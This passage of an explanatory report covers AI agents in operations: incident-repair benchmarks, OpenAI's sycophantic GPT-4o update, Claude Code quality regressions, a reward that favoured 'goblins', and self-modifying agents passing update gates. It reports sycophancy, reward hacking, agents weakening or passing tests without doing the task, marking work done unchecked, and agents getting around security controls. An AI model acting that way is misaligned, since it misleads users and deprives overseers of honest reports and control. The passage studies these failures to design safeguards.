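STRATUS restores the settings that Kubernetes records, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may not restore data inside an application or reverse interactions with outside systems. If a failed repair restarts a payment program and the program charges some customers twice, restoring its settings does not refund them. The restored version may also be unable to read data that the newer version wrote, which is why Amazon splits changes that could cause this into two phases.

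Undo also needs a signal that something went wrong. A repair may clear every alert but leave a hidden defect, such as a wrong setting. By the time the defect causes trouble, rolling back would also discard the good changes made since the repair. In such cases, Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend feature flags and small repairs that AI helps to write.

### Stronger agents in 2026

Several of the same researchers later built a harder benchmark with 90 problems. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, removed the loophole that let agents succeed with restarts and checked whether the service had really recovered. They also ran each problem again with brief, unrelated disturbances in the background, as in a real data centre. The agents repaired these shares of the failures:

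| Agent and model | Quiet system | With disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% |

STRATUS had the best result on a quiet system, which Clark and colleagues attribute to its undo-and-retry design. But Claude Code, a general coding agent, came within three points using the same model, and it did much better than STRATUS with disturbances. On 13 problems with kinds of failure missing from the older benchmarks, STRATUS repaired 59% on a quiet system and 31% with disturbances, while Claude Code repaired 74% and 77%.

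These results weaken the claim that agents need undo to repair a system successfully, at least with stronger models. They do not settle whether undo makes agents safer, because a success rate does not measure what a failed repair leaves behind. Two agents could each fail a quarter of the time, yet one might restore the original state after a failure while the other leaves half-finished changes.

The agents also often repaired failures without understanding them. On a quiet system, STRATUS repaired 89% of the failures it diagnosed correctly and 62% of those it diagnosed wrongly. All the agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, even when it was one of the unrelated disturbances. Sometimes they found evidence of the real cause and disregarded it.

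Longer tests are less encouraging. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents on faults that overlap and keep arriving, as they do in a live service. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often located the faults but rarely repaired them in time as the load grew. In *ORCA-Bench*, which the company Traversal co-wrote with university researchers, the best models identified the root cause of only 25% of incidents, and models named an implausible cause in up to 40%.

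### Should an agent respond first?

Engineer Boris Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that agents should replace people as first responders, and is building a product for this purpose. Tane says companies set their alarms to go off rarely to avoid waking engineers, whereas an agent can investigate thousands of weak signals, such as a 3% rise in response time, before they become outages. It would dismiss false alarms, repair what it could and call a person only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence already assembled. Tane suggests starting with one noisy alarm and a read-only agent, then comparing its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks.

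Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepts that agents will resolve many incidents but warns of complex ones that they cannot handle and try to repair anyway. By the time a person gets involved, the effects of several failed repairs have mixed with the original fault, and the agents may still be making changes. Hochstein also expects agents to become harder to predict as they become more capable, citing OpenAI's agents, which found ways around security controls while pursuing their goals.

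Both arguments can be right, because one concerns the average incident and the other the worst. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a month and an engineer needs an hour for each, or 6,000 minutes in total. An agent resolves 80 of them in 15 minutes each. It hands over the other 20 after 15 minutes, and an engineer then needs the usual hour. The total falls to 2,700 minutes, a saving of 3,300. If the agent prolonged a single incident, it would have to add 55 hours to cancel that saving. If that incident affected 100 times as many customers as an ordinary one, an extra 33 minutes would cancel it.

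Tane's plan relies on the agent to recognise when it needs help. Agents often settled on a wrong cause in SREGym and ORCA-Bench, which gives reason to doubt that they would. Tane's proposal partly avoids this problem, because the agent would often submit its repair as a pull request for an engineer to approve. However, an outage at night would then continue until someone woke up to approve the repair.

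Google uses an agent called AI Operator as a first responder to incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say it repairs minor incidents alone but needs approval for critical operations. It cannot change live systems directly. A separate control system first simulates each action, checks for conflicts with other work, and requires human approval if the risk looks too high. Engineers can stop all the agents' actions at once with a "Red Button". AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not report what share it resolved or how often it made one worse.

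A time limit enforced outside the agent would address part of Hochstein's concern. For example, if an incident were still open after 15 minutes, a fixed program could block the agent from making further changes and call an engineer, even if the agent judged that it was making progress. The engineer would also need a complete record of the agent's changes, kept where the agent could not alter it.

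## GPT-4o and Claude Code: AI updates that passed their tests and made the product worse

Health checks that count errors and measure response times don't detect when a chatbot starts to flatter its users or a coding agent forgets why it made an edit, because both still answer quickly and in the right format. An AI agent that deletes a database, by contrast, causes errors that somebody soon notices.

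Ordinary faults in AI products can be quick to fix. On 27 November 2026, requests to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 began to fail unusually often. Anthropic announced in the status notice *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) at 10:34 UTC that it had found the cause, and at 10:40 that it had deployed a fix. But when answer quality fell at OpenAI in 2025 and at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026, the companies took several days to several weeks to fix it.

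### GPT-4o: an update that test users liked

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says such a model gives answers that look better to whoever judges them without being better. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations and ChatGPT wrote lines celebrating hunger.

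OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Prepared questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |

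OpenAI also ran safety tests, but those that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. The expert testers did not mention it either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. OpenAI put the favourable measurements ahead of the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. An unattended pipeline would probably have launched it too, because it would have had only the measurements.

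OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making the kinds that score well more likely. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Its fuller account describes several changes that looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem together. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring, which weakened the influence of the main score that had been limiting sycophancy.

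The A/B test also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and a test that counts the same ratings then favours the new version. A larger or longer test would not have fixed this common-cause failure, because it would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the update.

OpenAI monitored the release for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The rollback could not undo anything users had already done on the new model's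 advice.

OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer interested users an early trial, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), OpenAI's safety report on an update to ChatGPT's models, identifies each version by its month of release. Publishing the report fits the promise to document smaller updates, but it isn't evidence that testers' doubts now have more influence on launch decisions.

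### Claude Code: three changes in seven weeks

On 23 April 2026 Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced weeks of complaints about its coding agent to three changes in the software around the model, which had not itself changed.

| Change | In effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | 34 days |
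| Fault that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 days |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | 4 days |

Reasoning effort sets how long the model thinks before it answers. At high effort, it sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests did show that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent answers, but much faster ones for most tasks. The company judged this a good trade and made medium the default, but users soon disagreed. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and after five weeks the company changed it back to high. Better tests might not have changed the original decision, because Anthropic already knew that medium effort made answers slightly worse.

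The second change was meant to save money and time by clearing the model's old reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to its reasons for earlier edits. The program was supposed to clear it once, but cleared it again at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working but became forgetful and repetitive.

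This fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after an hour's pause, and tests that run straight through never pause that long. Two unrelated changes also made it hard to reproduce. One was an experiment that ran only for Anthropic's staff, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

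Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its AI reviewer again. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the fault and Opus 4.6 did not. The test used only one fault, chosen because engineers already knew about it, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the newer reviewer would raise.

The third change was a system prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. Anthropic released the instruction on 16 April with a new model, Opus 4.7. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

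Releasing a prompt and a model together can hide such a loss. If the new model scores five points higher than the old one and the new prompt lowers the score by three, the product still improves by two points and passes a comparison with the previous release. To find the loss, engineers have to test the new model with and without the new prompt.

### How the changes hid one another

The complaints did not point to a single cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied with the date and with the features a person used. Two changes were active at once from 26 March to 7 April. After Anthropic restored high effort, anyone who resumed an idle session hit the second fault for three more days. An automatic system that measured the reversal by total complaints might have classed it as a failure and lowered the effort again.

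Anthropic had already had similar problems in August and September 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults. The first, on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change to traffic distribution unexpectedly made this worse, and in the worst hour 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. By then there were two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Engineers had exposed the other by removing an old workaround that masked it.

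Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation and opened an investigation only late that month. It made the first repairs in early September. Anthropic had released changes to canary groups and run its usual tests, but neither exposed the faults. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which protected users but made the faults harder to reproduce.

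Anthropic then promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing on its live systems. The 2026 faults instead arose in the program and instructions around the model. The earlier work may have helped the company rule out the servers, which it says it did immediately, but that work did not cover a session left idle for an hour.

Random assignment can separate the effects of overlapping changes. Suppose a company has 80,000 users and wants to test three changes, one of them to reasoning effort. It gives each change to a random half of the users, independently of the other two, which creates eight groups of about 10,000. To measure the effect of reasoning effort, it compares the 40,000 users at medium effort with the 40,000 at high effort. The other two changes are equally common in both halves, so they don't distort the comparison. Comparing the eight groups also reveals changes that do harm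 only in combination, as OpenAI suspects its changes did. This works only if the company records which versions each user has. AWS recommends giving all the parts of an agent release, including its prompts and settings, one shared label.

### What a fixed test set can detect

A fixed test set, a collection of questions or tasks with known answers, lets engineers check an update before any customer sees it. However, they can easily misjudge whether a small drop in the score is real or due to chance. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend comparing the old and new versions question by question instead of by average score.

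Let *b* be the number of questions that only the old version answers correctly, and *c* the number that only the new version does. If the two are equally good, *b* and *c* should be about equal. The test measures how far apart they are:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose the old version answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 470. If an engineer treats these as two unrelated samples, the drop of three percentage points has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and luck alone would produce a drop at least that large about 9% of the time. If the engineer instead compares the answers question by question, and the versions disagree on 100 questions, with only the old version right on 65 (*b*) and only the new one right on 35 (*c*), then z = 3 and luck would produce a drop at least that large only about 0.2% of the time. The other 900 questions add to the cost of the test without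 providing evidence about which version is better.

With this approach, Kübler and colleagues could detect drops as small as 0.3%. They developed it for changes that make a model cheaper or faster to run, which companies often make under pressure. IT之家's *OpenAI优化GPT-5.6 Sol并放宽使用限额* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes one such change in July 2026. After a launch pushed traffic to about twice its previous peak, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol more efficient, expecting to give subscribers about 10% more use. The article mentions no loss of quality, but a question-by-question comparison would suit this kind of change.

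No statistical method can find a fault that the test questions do not trigger. Anthropic's first tests of the brevity instruction may have accurately measured performance on the tasks they included but missed the kind of work that got worse. However, a broader set of tests produces more false alarms, so the same 3% drop in two models was more convincing than a drop in one.

### A grader that liked goblins

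An automatic grader, often another AI model, can score thousands of open-ended answers, but it may reward something its designers never intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how, over several versions, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, but no test score fell sharply.

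The cause was a training reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. The habit also spread to answers without that personality, probably in part because later training reused answers that contained these words.

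OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, about four months after it first clearly saw the pattern. GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the habit too, so engineers added an instruction to suppress it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Mentioning goblins does little harm, but a grader could favour false confidence or needless length in the same way. If a company had used this reward as a health check, the score could have risen as the habit spread, and counting the word would have helped only once somebody knew which word to count.

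### Ratings, completed tasks and complaints

Signals from live use take longer to arrive but reflect what people do with the product. The delays below are approximate because they depend on traffic and the kind of task.

| Signal | Usual delay | Main bias or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Minutes to hours, before release | Covers only situations that somebody thought to include |
| Automatic grader | Seconds to minutes per answer | May reward a style instead of quality |
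| User ratings | Hours to days | Favour agreeable answers and come only from people who choose to rate |
| Task completion | Minutes to days | Ignores extra effort and hidden defects in finished work |
| Complaints | Days to weeks | Come from the most motivated users and can spread by rumour |

Flattery can inflate a user's rating more easily than a task completion rate, because a program that an agent was asked to fix either works afterwards or does not. But Anthropic found in 2025 that its tests did not detect the harm partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks before and after an update, but needs 13 steps per task instead of 10. Each task now costs 30% more and the user waits longer. A health check should therefore also count steps, repeated attempts and corrections by the user.

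Some declines in quality have side effects that are much easier to measure than quality itself. The fault that discarded Claude's reasoning also stopped the system from reusing stored parts of the conversation, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowance faster than expected. Tracking how often *resumed* sessions reused stored text would probably have revealed the fault within a day, although an average over all sessions might have hidden it. Anthropic added a similarly simple check in 2025, for unexpected characters in answers.

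Complaints can reveal problems that no test covers, and they eventually led Anthropic to the causes in both years. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, notes that complaints about models getting worse are often unfounded, but that this decline was real. A pipeline that rolled back whenever complaints rose would reverse many sound updates. Specific evidence is more useful than the number of complaints. For example, Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files in early April, before Anthropic's report, according to *Mystery solved* (2026), a reposted news story. Complaints are least useful when users like the harmful behavior, as some did with GPT-4o's flattery.

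### A six-hour canary and a three-week delay

Vercel, a company that hosts websites, releases changes to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage, according to paddo. The post points out that six hours at 5% reveals nothing if a problem first shows up in complaints three weeks later. Suppose a product with a million daily users follows this schedule, and an update does harm that nobody reports until day 21:

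| Time since release began | Users with the update | Complaints about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 50,000 | 0 |
| 24 hours | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 21 days | 1,000,000 | The first arrive |

A harmless update would also have no complaints after six hours, so the canary cannot distinguish the two. Making it ten times larger would not help, because it needs to run longer. By day 21, the harmful version has accumulated about 20.2 million user-days of use. Keeping the update at 5% of users for the full three weeks would have limited this to 1.05 million, about a nineteenth as much. The same policy would also have delayed a good update by three weeks for the other 95%.

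In practice some people notice sooner. Suppose 1% of users eventually complain, after three weeks on average, and the delays follow an exponential distribution, so early complaints are more common than late ones. Of the 500 complaints the canary group will eventually make, about six arrive within six hours. If one user in 500 complains about something else each day, the group also makes 25 unrelated complaints in that time, give or take five, so the six are easy to miss. After a week there are about 140 extra complaints on top of 700 unrelated ones, which usually vary by about 26. Real complaint counts vary more than this because people read and repeat one another's complaints, but keeping the update at 5% of users for a week could still reveal a problem that six hours is too short to show.

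A company that can't delay its updates that long could release to 95% of users and keep a random 5% on the old version for several weeks. This does little to limit the harm, but it allows a fair comparison. Without such a group, the company can compare this month's complaints only with last month's, and that comparison has the same weakness as ReleaseBot's at Slack.

Anthropic promised soak periods (another name for bake time), broader tests and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude Code less intelligent. It also promised to test every system prompt change on each model and have more staff use the exact version customers get. It did not specify in the report how long the soak periods will last or what result would trigger a rollback. Even a long soak period could have caught the fault in idle sessions only if Anthropic had measured those sessions in particular.

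## Agents that update themselves: passing a test by chance or by design

People designed and approved the updates that made GPT-4o and Claude Code worse. Some AI agents now propose changes to their own code, instructions or memory, and an automatic gate controls which ones are installed. An agent can try hundreds of changes in the time a human team needs for a few, so it has many more chances to find one that passes the gate without improving the agent.

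### A coding agent that rewrites its own code

The Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is one working system of this kind. It keeps the same language model but changes the scaffold, the code around the model that controls how the agent searches and edits files and checks its work. The system runs a version of the agent on programming tasks and records what it did. It then picks a promising version and has it edit its own code in response to a failure. The agent may also compare its failures on two tasks, or compare its own attempt with that of a version from another branch.

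The system keeps the code and test results of every version in a family tree, so it can return to any earlier version and branch from it. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), an overview of such systems, contrasts this with the simpler method of repeatedly patching a single version. That method is easier to audit, but an early design choice can block later improvements.

After 24 rounds of self-modification and 200 task runs, the best agents compared with the starting agent as follows:

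| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, exercises in several programming languages | 50.8% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after evolving on Polyglot | 41.7% | 55.0% |

The first two rows come from sets of 60 tasks that the system also used while evolving. The last two are stronger evidence, because the agent had not evolved on those tests.

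Liu and colleagues ran everything in isolated containers without network access, and the agents could not see the private tests. They warn that a faulty edit to one version can persist in all versions descended from it, and that giving these agents access to live systems would require a new safety review.

### A hundred tries at a 5% gate

Suppose a gate wrongly passes 5% of harmful updates. That may be acceptable for a single update, but if an agent submits 100 harmful candidates and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets in is:

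1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

On average, five bad changes get in. The chance that at least one gets in passes 50% at the fourteenth candidate. The arithmetic is the same as for false alarms across many metrics, but here each error installs a bad change instead of blocking a good one.

A hundred harmful candidates is a realistic number. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small language models rewrite their own instructions and tested every rewrite on 600 separate questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4–39% of later rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace.

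Choosing the highest score makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent answers 60% of all possible questions correctly and the gate tests it on 40. Luck alone moves the score by about 7.7 percentage points either way (one standard error). If the gate scores four equally good versions with independent errors and keeps the best, the winner's score is on average about eight points too high, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. With 16 versions, the bias is about 14 points.

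Many self-improving systems reuse one small set of questions and keep any change that raises the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small models when no real improvement was available. The agents still installed 13 to 21 changes per run. On a larger set of fresh questions, 72–100% of those changes brought no improvement or did harm. The weakest model lost about five points of accuracy.

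The same thing happens with larger models and harder tasks. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, retested every version from 16 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The systems' own scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but in the retest the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. In a separate test with 100 candidate instructions, the higher-scoring of two candidates was the better one only 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Some candidates really were better, but one run per task was too noisy to identify them.

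By this standard, the Mendel system's gain on Polyglot is much too large to be luck. Its ten-point gain on SWE-bench Verified amounts to six more tasks out of 60, and luck could explain part of that.

### Fresh questions, stricter thresholds and fewer tries

The simplest remedy is to test the chosen version on questions that were not used to choose it. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, systems that reused 16 questions ended with scores 13 to 20 points above their real accuracy, compared with 1 to 5 points for systems that reused 256. Testing the starting version and a late version on 64 fresh questions removed the average error in the reported gain, for about a tenth of the cost of the run. Single estimates were still off by about six points, so this test can expose a large false gain but is too imprecise to confirm a small improvement.

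However, fresh questions run out. If the agent uses its result on a question to revise its proposal, that question is no longer fresh for the next version. Even a plain "pass" or "fail" gives the agent a little information about the test each time.

The gate can also become stricter with every try. Let α be the total chance of error that the company accepts, and give the *j*th candidate only this share of it:

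αⱼ = 6α / (π²j²)

These shares never add up to more than α, however many candidates follow, because the sum of 1/j² is π²/6. With α at 5%, the first candidate is allowed a 3% chance of passing wrongly, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. The first ten candidates use up 94% of the total, so an agent that submits poor ideas early makes it harder for its later, better ones to pass. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a related design, in which each edit uses a shrinking part of an error budget and the agent stops changing once the budget runs out.

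ZayxShawn's stricter gate keeps a score that starts at 1 and changes only on questions where the old and new versions disagree. The gate multiplies the score by 1.5 when the new version is right and by 0.5 when the old one is, and it installs the update if the score reaches 20. The new version can get there by being right on eight of these questions in a row, or on 11 out of 13. An update that is no better than the old version has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if the gate checks the score after every question. In the main tests, this gate installed the one real improvement and nothing else. When a weaker improvement of 18 points was available, it gained 14 of them. But the 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so the guarantee alone would still allow an average of five out of every hundred harmful candidates to be installed.

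A cooldown that limits attempts per period gives an agent fewer chances to pass by luck. Suppose the gate wrongly passes one harmful candidate in 2,000. If an agent submits ten harmful candidates a day, or 3,650 a year, the chance that at least one passes within the year is 84%. At two a week, the chance is 5%.

The limit should count attempts at the final test rather than installations, because each attempt is another chance to pass by chance alone. The agent can still try any number of ideas on practice questions and submit only the most promising. The pause between attempts also gives the company time to collect new questions.

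Stricter gates can reject good updates. In Hu and Tang's experiments, no rule they tried reliably beat simply keeping the highest-scoring version over a whole run. A standard significance test lost 7 and 12 points of real improvement on one task because it rejected too many good rewrites. They suggest that the simple rule may partly correct itself, because a lucky version's inflated score is hard for the next candidate to beat. They also did not confirm that the simple rule makes agents worse over time. A strict gate is therefore easier to justify when a bad update would do serious harm than when the aim is to improve a research prototype as fast as possible.

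### When the evaluator is too generous

Larger samples reduce luck but do nothing about an evaluator that consistently scores the new version too high. If a grader favours a habit, as OpenAI's training reward favoured goblins, an agent that picks up the habit will pass more easily however many questions it answers. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a gate that measures this bias for each update and subtracts it. It works as follows:

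1. The agent proposes an update, and the system freezes it so that nobody can adjust it during the test.
2. The usual evaluator compares the old and new versions on fresh tasks.
3. On a second fresh sample, the gate compares the evaluator's scores with those of a more trusted method, such as an exact automatic check or people who do not know which version they are judging.
4. The gate calculates a cautious estimate of the improvement, which has to exceed a margin set in advance on at least one main measure.
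5. No protected ability may fall more than a set amount below a fixed reference version.
6. The update must also pass mandatory checks, such as limits on which tools the agent may use. A high score cannot make up for failing one.
7. A canary runs the new version with limited traffic and permissions. The agent may not change itself during this stage, because the version under observation would no longer be the one that passed.

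The fixed reference in step 5 prevents slow decline. If each update could be one point worse than the version before it, the agent could be 20 points worse after 20 updates. Comparing every update with a fixed reference keeps the total loss within one point. Replacing the reference requires its own test, and the losses permitted at each replacement add up.

The cautious estimate in step 4 is:

measured improvement − allowance for luck − (estimated bias + its own allowance for luck)

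Lonkar simulated this gate and a simpler one that makes the same allowance for luck in the measured improvement but trusts the evaluator. Each simulated campaign had ten candidates, each equally likely to be good or harmful. Good ones raised the score by 25 points and harmful ones lowered it by 10. To pass, an update had to show an improvement of at least five points. With 5,000 observations in each sample and an evaluator that overstated every improvement by 25 points, the typical figures for the first candidate work out as follows:

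| | Good update | Harmful update |
|---|---|---|
| True change | +25 | −10 |
| Change according to the evaluator | +50 | +15 |
| Simple gate's estimate | +46 | +11 |
| Governed gate's estimate | +12 | −23 |

The simple gate passes both updates, while the governed gate passes only the good one. Over 3,000 campaigns under these conditions, the simple gate adopted at least one harmful update in 2,997 and the governed gate in none. By chance, about three campaigns in 3,000 should contain no harmful candidates, so the simple gate probably failed in every campaign that contained one. Using sixteen times as much data did not change either result.

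The simple gate failed only because the bias was so large. With no bias or a bias of 10 points, it adopted no harmful updates in any of the 3,000 campaigns. For the first candidate, it starts to fail at a bias of about 19 points, the sum of the 10 points of harm, the five-point margin and the four-point allowance for luck. A company whose evaluator inflates scores only slightly may therefore gain little from the more complicated gate.

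### What the extra caution costs

With 5,000 observations in each sample, the governed gate accepted between 52.6% and 76.2% of good updates, depending on the bias, while the simple gate accepted all of them. With 20,000, the governed gate accepted all of them too, but this requires 20,000 comparisons with the trusted method for every measure of every candidate. At one minute per comparison, a person would take 333 hours to check each measure of each candidate. The design is practical only where a program can do most of the trusted checking, for example by running the code.

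Later candidates also need more observations, because Lonkar's gate gives each one a smaller share of the allowed error. In one of Lonkar's planning examples, reliably passing an update that beats the margin by ten points takes about 85,000 observations per measure for the first candidate and 232,000 for the hundredth.

The simulation contained no real agent. Lonkar chose the size of the good and harmful effects and made them easy to separate, so the results show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, not how often real evaluators are this biased. In another simulation, Lonkar broke one of those assumptions. The evaluator again overstated improvements by 25 points, but the tasks used to measure the bias showed only five points of it. The governed gate then adopted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns, despite 100,000 observations in each sample. This could easily happen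 if a company measured the bias on simple tasks and the agent had learned to get inflated scores from the evaluator on difficult ones.

### Why the author should not control the test

Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task. When Zeng and colleagues repaired evaluations that allowed this, the median reported gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Allowing for luck doesn't help, because an update that exploits a test would keep passing it. If an agent under pressure to raise its score can edit a test, it will also find weakening the test easier than getting better at difficult work.

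An agent that writes its own tests can repeat its mistakes in them, even if it isn't trying to cheat. Suppose it misreads 4% of its tasks and bases the tests on the same misreadings. The tests catch none of these errors, so 4% of its changes are wrong but pass. If tests written by someone else catch four in five of these errors, that share falls to 0.8%.

*RegenHarness* (2026) describes a robot-control system that revises its own configuration and enforces this separation through permissions. The program that proposes updates cannot weaken the acceptance test, or the gate that installs updates, or the robot's lower-level safety controls. In a software company, the same protection should cover the test questions, the grading code, the thresholds, the reference version and the count of attempts. These are all part of what Barnes and colleagues call control-plane authority. An agent can still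 usefully suggest new tests if somebody else approves them and the agent cannot remove old ones.

When agents are left to verify their own work, they often run no check. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 real working sessions with a coding agent between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human request to the next, and looked at the 893 in which the agent edited code. They estimate that 23.4% of these ended without any independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1–35.7%). The agent also marked 322 to-do items as completed after making edits. For 186 of them (57.8%), no check had run between the last edit and the agent's report that the work was done.

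When the agent checked its work, it usually ran the changed program or looked at the result in a browser. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of its checks. Khan and K S count a check even if it failed, so the share of changes with a successful check may be lower still. However, they could not see any testing the developer did outside the agent. All the sessions came from one developer using one product, so the percentages may be quite different elsewhere.

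In these sessions, a developer was there to receive each result. An unattended pipeline should instead accept a change only if a separate system ran a required check after the last edit and the check passed. An agent's statement that it has tested the change should not count as passing that check.

### Rolling back an agent's memory

The Mendel system can return to an earlier version by loading its code. That is enough for an agent that starts each task from scratch, but many agents keep notes between sessions, and restoring the old code leaves those notes unchanged.

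Suppose the online shop's support agent misreads an e-mail and stores the note "island parcels travel free". It later copies the note into a summary of delivery rules, writes a standard reply based on the summary and refunds ten customers. Deleting the original note does not correct the summary or the reply. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a rollback must therefore cover both the original memory and any information derived from it, such as summaries.

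Most memory systems do not trace what follows from a stored fact. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) tested such systems and found that 92.4–99.7% of the agents' later actions still depended on information the researchers had invalidated. Those actions can still be correct, but outdated conclusions do cause errors. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), agents answered 90.7% of questions correctly when researchers corrected a fact but left an old conclusion drawn from it in memory. Removing the conclusion as well raised accuracy to 99.6%. The longer an error remained undiscovered, the more conclusions the agent built on it.

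A company can restore a complete snapshot of the agent's memory from before the error, but the agent then loses everything useful it has learned since. The company can instead trace the consequences of the error. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a method that maps which memories led to which conclusions and actions. The method keeps any conclusion that has independent support and repeats only the affected work. It quarantines the faulty notes, so engineers can examine them but the agent cannot use them. MemoRepair, the system described in *MEMOREPAIR*, also withdraws everything that may be affected before repairs begin, so the agent doesn't act on a bad summary during them.

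Tracing works only if the agent recorded its sources when it wrote each note. If the summary in the example has no link to the misread e-mail, the repair program cannot detect that the summary is wrong. The company therefore needs snapshots as a backup, and should store each one with a version of the agent's code that can read it.

Neither method recovers the ten refunds, because these systems, like STRATUS, can restore only what they control. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, finds that rollback is the rarest capability in agents with lasting memory, and that reversing effects outside the agent is rarer still.

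The record of failed updates and the count of attempts should be kept in a separate log that the agent cannot change, so that they survive a rollback of its memory. If the rollback erases the record of a failed update, the agent may propose the same update again, and if it resets the count, the gate's thresholds become too lenient.

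## Waiting before updating: dependency cooldowns and the patching outages of November 2026

A company can decide when its own people and agents submit changes, but not when outsiders change the code its software depends on. Most programs contain outside components, called packages or dependencies, which their developers publish on public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Packages use other packages, so even a small web application may depend on several hundred. A new version of any of them may appear on any day, and it may fix a security flaw, introduce a bug or contain an attack.

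### How a poisoned version spreads

Few teams look for new versions by hand. An update bot, such as GitHub's Dependabot, checks the registries and opens a pull request when it finds a newer version. Some pipelines merge that request automatically if the tests pass. Others fetch the newest acceptable version at each build, without a pull request.

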